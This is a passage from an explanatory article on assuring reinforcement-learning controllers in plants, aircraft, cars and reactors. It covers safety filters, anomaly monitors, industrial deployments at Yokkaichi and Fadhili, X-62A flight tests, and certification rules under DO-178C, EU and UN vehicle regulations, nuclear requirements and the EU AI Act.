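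A tank, for example, might have to stay below 80 per cent full. Its level $x$ changes at the commanded rate $u$, so $dx/dt = u$ in per cent per minute. With $h = 80 - x$, the condition becomes $u \le \alpha(80 - x)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per minute and the tank is 70 per cent full, the filter allows a rise of at most 1 per cent per minute. It reduces a command of 3 to 1 and leaves a command of 0.5 unchanged. At 78 per cent full, the limit is 0.2.

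Filters can also prevent a policy from completing its task. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), small drones reproduced the motion of a simulated inspection spacecraft. In one experiment the filter enforced the speed limits on a policy trained without regard to safety, but its frequent interventions kept the policy from inspecting every point.

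### When the filter shares the simulator's error

The guarantee for the tank depends on $dx/dt = u$ being true. Suppose the valve acts ten minutes late, and the policy always asks for the fastest permitted rise, starting at 70 per cent. The level stays at 70 for the first ten minutes, so the filter keeps allowing 1 per cent per minute. Over the next ten minutes the level climbs to 80. The filter reduces the permitted rate during that climb, but the reduced commands take effect only in the following ten minutes, when they add another 5 per cent and bring the level to 85.

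If the engineers trained the policy in a simulator without the delay, the same error makes both the policy and the filter fail. The policy may have learned that running the tank nearly full earns the most reward, since the filter always stops it in time in simulation. Testing the two together in the same simulator would not reveal the error, however many tests the engineers ran.

A filter can allow for a known delay by counting the inflow already ordered, and for a bounded error by lowering the rates it permits. For example, a hidden inflow of up to 0.3 per cent per minute would let the level settle as high as 83 per cent, but subtracting 0.3 from every permitted rate keeps it at or below 80. Both corrections require measurements from the plant. A separate float switch that shuts a second valve protects the tank without relying on the simulator.

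Flight tests have shown a mild version of this problem. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The filter continually predicted where a backup turn would take the aircraft, and blended that turn into the pilot's commands as the safety margin shrank. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). The filter's model treated the load factor as a simple lag that cannot overshoot, so the team enforced its limits by clipping the commands to the permitted range. In flight, the load factor exceeded those limits by fractions of a g.

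Singletary and his colleagues count all 14 test points, flown in September 2024, as successes, though his company develops this kind of technology. A human pilot flew every one, so the tests provide evidence about the filter but not about its use with a learned policy. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter over a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

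### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also hand over when the inputs look unlike those in training. One common measure is the distance

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training inputs. It can flag an odd combination of readings even if each reading is ordinary. It can miss a plant that has changed behind normal readings, such as the room with the dirty cooling coil. Comparing the simulator's predictions with the measurements catches more of those cases.

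False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 normal reading in 1,000. With one check a minute, that is about 43 false alarms a month. If conditions leave the training range once a month, only 1 alarm in 44 is genuine, and operators will learn to ignore the alarms. At 10,000 checks a second, the same detector would raise 10 false alarms every second.

Waiting for three flags in a row would reduce the fast detector's false alarms to about one every 28 hours if sensor errors were independent. These errors often persist, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays the handover by two steps, which lowers the threshold in the unstable plant from 0.50 to 0.12.

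An operator acting as the fallback needs even more time to notice the alarm, understand it and act. The British guideline EEMUA 191, cited in Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*, recommends at most one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. The detector's alarms count toward that limit along with all the others.

BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports preliminary company results from a Texas refinery, where Honeywell's advisory system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. To judge whether such warnings are reliable enough to help, an operator would also need to know how many were false and how many events the system missed.

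### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest-running case is a column in Japan that purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional automation could not hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. Yokogawa, a control-systems company, supplied the learned controller and ran the project with the plant's owner, JSR, whose rubber business later became ENEOS Materials (Yokogawa, 2022).

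The team trained the policy in a plant simulator, then checked its commands against past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report sponsored by Yokogawa. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

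The companies say that the test needed no manual takeover and produced no off-specification product. That record alone is compatible with about 31 takeovers a year. They also say that the policy has since run for more than four years without model-related problems. If that account is complete, the rate of such problems would be below about 0.75 a year. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the policy used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, but describes no adjustment for weather or feedstock.

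In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that during the 35 days operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. On a hazardous plant, operators should be free to stop the policy before asking. Stopping it probably means going back to manual adjustment, since conventional control had never managed these valves. After four years, some operators may have little recent practice at this, so they need regular drills.

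### Other process plants in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa (2025) reports that several learned agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses an amine solution to strip carbon dioxide and toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them through the existing control system to keep its safety functions. Its initial results show amine and steam use down 10 to 15 per cent and power use down about 5 per cent. Yokogawa does not say how long the agents had been running or what limits applied to their commands, and the detailed evaluation was still under way.

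Evonik uses models built from more than a million simulations to recommend operating conditions at sites in Germany and Belgium, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Operators still review the recommendations, but Evonik is developing automatic transfer to the control system. The company's researchers associate a dashboard based on one model with a 6 per cent drop in daily steam use. In June, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a more ambitious product, meant to run control rooms autonomously for Borouge International.

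### Learned flight control on the X-62A

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, on several flights over a few days, with a safety pilot on board who could take over. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported no major issues but some differences from simulation, which it did not specify (*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). It had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which it says saved a year or more.

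The programme made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and went on to fly mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and then flew the aircraft nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second apart. A safety pilot could hardly diagnose a bad command in that time, so the protection has to act earlier or automatically. Officials told Defense News (2024) that the agents performed well, but would not say how often they won.

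In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* claimed that an agent using real infrared sensor data made 27 intercepts of a live target in eight flights. A safety pilot is aboard all such test flights, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

### Changes after approval

Approval applies to one version of the policy on the plant as it was at the time. If either changes, the tests to repeat depend on what changed.

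| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Recalibrated or new sensor | Replay of recent logs with corrected readings; shadow operation; monitor thresholds |
| Worn or replaced valve, pump or motor | Delay and range of the part; recovery by the fallback; short takeovers |
| New control computer or software | Hardware in the loop, with injected faults |
| New feedstock or wider limits | Simulator accuracy in the new range; recovery by the fallback; limited authority |
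| Retrained policy | All stages |
| New monitor, filter or fallback | Injected faults and recovery, even if the policy is unchanged |

Recalibration looks harmless but may not be, as with the miscalibrated chiller thermometer in the commercial-building trial.

Equipment ages gradually, with no single event to prompt a retest, so tests need to be repeated on a schedule. If wear reduces the actuator's range in the unstable plant from ±0.3 to ±0.2, the monitor's threshold for a three-step handover has to drop from 0.12 to 0.08. The policy may still perform well in normal operation even though the fallback can no longer recover the plant from the old threshold.

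A team can retrain a controller quickly when the plant has strong independent protection. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A aircraft's safety trip system with letting the team update agents and fly them again within hours. But the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, so those flights are not a track record for any single controller.

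According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use at Yokkaichi after the plant was modified during a shutdown. But Yokogawa later reported that a new version started in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the claim is weak evidence that the policy tolerates changes to the plant. Staff there are now building another version and say they can return to the current one if it doesn't work. That is a good precaution as long as the plant stays the same. If the new version is installed at the same time as a new valve, the old version will never have run with that valve and will need its own short takeovers before anyone relies on it.

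## Certification in aviation, road vehicles and nuclear plants

The owner of a chemical plant can largely decide when a learned controller is ready to run, but an outside authority must first approve one for an airliner, a nuclear reactor or a driverless car sold in Europe. The authority works from laws, guidance and industry standards. An applicant may replace the guidance with a different argument if the authority accepts it, and the industry standards bind only those who agree to follow them.

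### Why neural networks fit aviation software rules poorly

US law requires the designer of a large aeroplane to show that any catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" and can't result from a single fault (14 CFR 25.1309). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets "extremely improbable" as about one failure per billion flight hours, which no test programme can demonstrate. Manufacturers therefore show how carefully they developed and checked their software instead of estimating its failure rate. Nearly all follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept as one way to comply.

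DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In hand-written flight software, an engineer can point to the lines that stop the nose from rising too far. A policy with 50,000 weights may obey the same limit, but no particular weights are responsible for it. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the underlying difference, which is that developers infer such functions from data instead of coding them from requirements.

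Structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised, suits learned controllers even less. For the most critical software, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, so a decision with three conditions needs at least four tests. This works well for hand-written code, where dangerous behaviour is often in a branch that no test has run.

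The program that runs a simple neural network has hardly any branches. It multiplies stored weights by inputs, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. A single input normally produces both positive and negative sums somewhere in the network, so one test can achieve full coverage of the code, even though the network could still command a dive on the next input. Retraining can change every weight without altering the code, so coverage would stay at 100 per cent.

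In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on certifying AI. Its 2021 gap analysis found existing standards inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI (Warwick, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*). The committee has since been drafting a replacement process for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Slides from August 2025 gave June 2026 as the publication target (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. An applicant can't use a draft as an accepted means of compliance.

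### What EASA and the FAA have proposed

EASA has published guidance in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or share decisions with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA's rulemaking is a separate, slower process. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, and it planned a second notice for 2026 to add them to the rules for each branch of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The first notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, Unmanned Airspace reports. EASA's proposed guidance does include reinforcement learning, the method behind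 most policies in this field.

Rules written for supervised learning are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets and whether the data are representative. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no labelled dataset, so the equivalent question is whether the simulator represents the aircraft, including in states that only the new policy would reach. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) makes a similar point about AMLAS, an established method for building safety arguments about supervised learning, and proposes a version adapted to reinforcement learning. The paper demonstrates this version on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding with anything. The adapted method is a useful template,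 but the example is very different from a flight-control system.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a work plan and does not create a means of compliance. It separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Almost all the tokamak and robot policies described earlier are frozen. Policies that keep adapting on the machine, as the builders of the joystick robot recommend, would be much harder to approve, because the version in flight would no longer be the one the authority examined.

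ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard practice, offers an alternative to assuring the network itself. The applicant uses a Simplex arrangement and develops its monitor and fallback with the rigour required for the hazard. The authority still has to accept this approach for the particular aircraft. The approach is better suited to functions with a simple safe alternative, such as levelling the wings, than to the last few metres of a landing.

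### Simulation and precedent in aviation

Aviation authorities already accept calculations in place of some flight tests. For performance and handling, the US rule for large aeroplanes (14 CFR 25.21) requires the calculations to be based on test results and to be as accurate as those results. This is hard to achieve for the unusual states in which a learned controller is most likely to fail, because nobody has test results for them.

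Under DO-330, the companion standard for software tools, a development tool needs its own qualification if it could introduce an error that later checks might miss. An inaccurate training simulator can introduce an error into the policy, so the applicant would have to qualify the simulator or verify the finished policy by means that don't depend on it. EASA applies the same reasoning to AI tools, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

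The approved system most similar to a simulator-trained policy is ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its developers formulated the problem as a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming on a model of how aircraft move. They tested the result in flight and on large sets of simulated encounters, and an FAA technical standard order now covers it. However, the stored policy is a table in which engineers can inspect every entry, and the optimisation doesn't rely on trial and error. Verification researchers often use neural-network versions of such tables as test cases, but the FAA's approval doesn't cover those versions.

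No civil authority appears to have publicly approved a neural-network policy for a flight-critical control function. The X-62A flights were military experiments, so they don't count as civil certification.

### Road vehicles in Europe

Car makers work with three voluntary standards that address different causes of harm. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a steering motor that stops responding. ISO 21448 deals with a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the other two to AI and covers topics such as training data. Contracts between car makers and suppliers often require these standards, but complying with them doesn't amount to approval of the vehicle.

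In the EU, vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park must meet the binding rules of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* to be approved. As published in 2022, the regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more overall than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. This benchmark is much easier to measure against than one failure per billion hours, since the police and insurers already count crashes by human drivers.

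The regulation includes physical tests. For example, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h, keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, and not brake hard for a manhole cover. Because a short list of staged events can't represent a whole city, manufacturers may also submit simulated evidence.

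The European Commission requires a credibility assessment of the simulator before its results can count toward certification. The assessment covers five properties: what the simulator can do, how well it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating conditions. The manufacturer must document the acceptance thresholds for its models, keep every simulator version that produced certification data, and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. The assessment defines an envelope within which the authority will accept simulated results, much like NASA's distinction between permitted and actual use.

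This is probably the most developed legal scheme for simulated evidence in the three sectors. It prevents some common abuses, such as quoting results from a version that the team has since corrected, but it can't make an accurate simulator complete. PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026), a new specification published in October 2026, adds a procedure for qualifying whole virtual test environments in both open and closed loop. It leaves the validation of individual models, such as sensor models, to other documents.

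### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved two regulations on automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 treaty, and a parallel global technical regulation is for countries that use other systems, such as the United States. According to the UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

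As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The treaty's procedure takes longer than the month or so that UN News expected.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. The manufacturer supports the safety case with what the UN calls a multi-pillar method, which combines simulation, track tests, public-road trials, an audit and later reporting.

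Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, quotes paragraphs on how assessors judge these tests. The manufacturer must set a target for how much of the operating conditions its scenarios cover, and assessors then consider the combined coverage of all the tests. Simulation could therefore fill gaps in track testing. This makes sense for rare combinations of traffic and weather, provided the simulator is accurate for the conditions missing from the track. Coverage also depends on the list of scenarios, so a set of tests can reach its target without including a flooded underpass if nobody listed one.

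The authority then runs some tests of its own. A European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would allow it to run them virtually, within the simulator's scope. If the authority used the manufacturer's simulator, it would check for errors in the policy but not for effects that the simulator omits. At least some of these tests should therefore take place on the road or the track.

Negotiators have not yet decided whether simulation may replace physical tests in other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open issues include how to qualify assessors and define credibility levels, and what safety margin to require for simulation error.

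### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal authority examines a driving system before the vehicle goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate crashes and order a recall afterwards. States may add conditions, as California does by requiring permits for driverless testing and service.

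The new global regulation doesn't change this by itself, because a country that votes for such a text still decides whether to put it into its own law. The US government supported the regulation and said it intended to publish the draft for public comment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the draft and notes that authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

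American companies can therefore learn from driving on public roads sooner, and the public bears more of the risk while they do. European authorities see the evidence earlier but must judge it with fewer miles of real operation.

Some driving systems that contain neural networks have legal approval. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for slow motorway traffic under an earlier UN regulation on lane keeping. Such an approval covers the vehicle's whole driving system, including its redundant sensors and conventional safety checks, so it isn't a precedent for a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and has sole control of the steering and brakes.

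### Nuclear requirements

Nuclear regulators classify equipment by its role in preventing or controlling an accident. For safety systems, US law (10 CFR 50.55a(h)) incorporates an industry standard, IEEE 603, which requires that the safety function survive any single failure and that redundant channels be independent of one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued guidance endorsing another standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, for computers in safety systems. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, so applicants need to check these references against the current text.

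The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation prescribes less, but the operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and justify its choices. For a computer-based safety system, the regulator expects evidence of excellent development and, separately, independent checks of the finished product.

Both regulators have worked on AI without making binding rules for it. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) outlines levels of autonomy, from AI that gives people insights to machines that make decisions without human intervention. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US regulators recommend judging each application by the consequences of a failure and the degree of autonomy. The paper offers shared principles rather than a standard that an operator can comply with.

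The nuclear industry has long experience with simulated evidence, because utilities cannot rupture a main cooling pipe as a test. Operators use computer models of such accidents, and NRC guidance describes how to check the models against experiments in scaled-down test facilities. These models predict how the reactor responds to equipment whose behaviour is specified beforehand. With a learned controller, the analyst would also have to bound the controller's behaviour.

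### One pump in three roles

Suppose a team uses a plant simulator to train a policy that sets the speed of the pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators. What the team has to prove depends on how the operator uses the policy.

As an advisory tool, the policy recommends speeds and a person enters them. The operator of the plant has to show that people can recognise and reject bad advice, and that the software can't write to the control system and doesn't open a route for a cyberattack. In the United States, using the policy this way would usually not need the NRC's prior approval. The existing limits and alarms still apply to whatever speed the person chooses.

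The policy is classified as non-safety equipment. It controls the feedwater pumps directly, while separate safety systems can shut down the reactor and supply emergency water. The plant's safety analysis already assumes that the feedwater sometimes fails or surges. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the licensee may install the policy without prior approval only if, among other conditions, doing so doesn't more than minimally increase the frequency of such accidents or make a new type of accident possible.

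A single policy for all the pumps could fail that test even if it is more reliable than the old controllers. Separate PID loops would rarely fail together, but one bad output from the policy could drive every pump to full speed and overcool the reactor. The team could give each pump an independent speed limit, or ask the NRC for a licence amendment and analyse the new event. This kind of control is the most promising role for a learned controller, because better control can bring savings and the safety case doesn't depend on the policy being right.

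A policy that controlled the emergency pumps, which cool the reactor after the normal supply has failed, would be safety-class equipment and would need to meet the full requirements for independence, testing and predictable response. Installing the same policy in every redundant channel would protect against a broken computer but not against a situation that the policy handles badly, so the designers would probably need a different, simpler system as a backup.

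International guidance suggests that an operator should claim no better than about one failure per 10,000 demands for a single software-based safety system. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. If each lasted an hour, ten test rigs could run them all in just over four months. That many tests is achievable, unlike the number needed in aviation. The difficulty is showing that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones closely enough, including the sensor faults and blocked valves that come with them.

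No nuclear regulator appears to have publicly approved a learned controller for a safety-class function in a power reactor. There is also little reason to seek such approval. For example, a simple switch and a few relays can start emergency pumps when the water level falls below a set point.

### Fusion machines

A tokamak has no chain reaction that can run away, and several countries regulate fusion separately from fission. In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to license fusion machines under its rules for radioactive by-product material instead of its reactor rules, and Congress wrote that approach into law the next year. The UK's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from nuclear site licences. But France licensed ITER, the large international tokamak, as a nuclear installation.

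Under the lighter regimes, the regulator is mainly concerned with how much tritium or activated dust could escape, so a plasma controller that can cause a disruption isn't automatically safety equipment. If the vessel and building contain both materials after the worst disruption, the controller's failure may not endanger the public, though the operator would still want strong evidence before risking the machine. If the case for containment depends on disruptions being rare, however, the controller's failure rate becomes part of the safety argument.

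### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies certain safety components as high-risk AI. Providers of these components must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the components are accurate and robust. How these duties apply depends on the sector.

The EU AI Act applies to aircraft and road vehicles through existing sector law. Authorities must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for each sector, and applicants then comply with those rules. EASA notes that the Act amends Europe's basic aviation regulation for this purpose. EASA's NPA 2025-07 refers to the Act because of this requirement.

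Power plants come under a different part of the Act, which covers safety components used in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act's preamble describes these as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, a learned monitor that stops an overheating pump would be high-risk, but the policy that sets the pump's normal speed probably would not be. However, the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, so an operator would need legal advice. The same part covers critical digital infrastructure, but probably not a controller that only saves cooling energy in a data centre.

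These duties don't apply yet because, according to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products under EU product law. For aircraft and cars, the relevant date is when the sector's own rules take effect.

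### Do the rules block useful systems?

Developers can fairly object that some existing tests measure the wrong thing, since neither structural coverage nor requirement tracing shows whether a neural network flies well. Waiting also delays any safety benefits. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, including in ways that conventional methods couldn't.

Regulators can answer that a better-fitting standard would not supply the missing evidence. Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable whatever the technology. Hand-written software meets this requirement through a development process that engineers have trusted for decades, but nobody yet knows which training process deserves the same trust. A safety case is more flexible than a checklist, but its conclusion is no more reliable than the simulator and tests that support it. *First UN Global Regulations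 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, accordingly calls the new UN rules the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

The two sides disagree most about updates. A Dutch proposal of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have authorities audit how a car maker develops and monitors its AI instead of re-approving each new version of a model. Manufacturers could then correct a dangerous fault within days, but a sound development process doesn't guarantee that the retrained model is safe. A reasonable compromise would allow small updates once they pass a fixed set of tests, some on real vehicles, and still require full approval for changes to the sensors, the operating conditions or the fallback.

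How much is lost under the rules also depends on what else could do the job. Relays control emergency pumps well, so refusing a learned controller there loses almost nothing. But refusing neural networks in a driverless car would rule out the car, because nobody has written conventional software that recognises pedestrians reliably.
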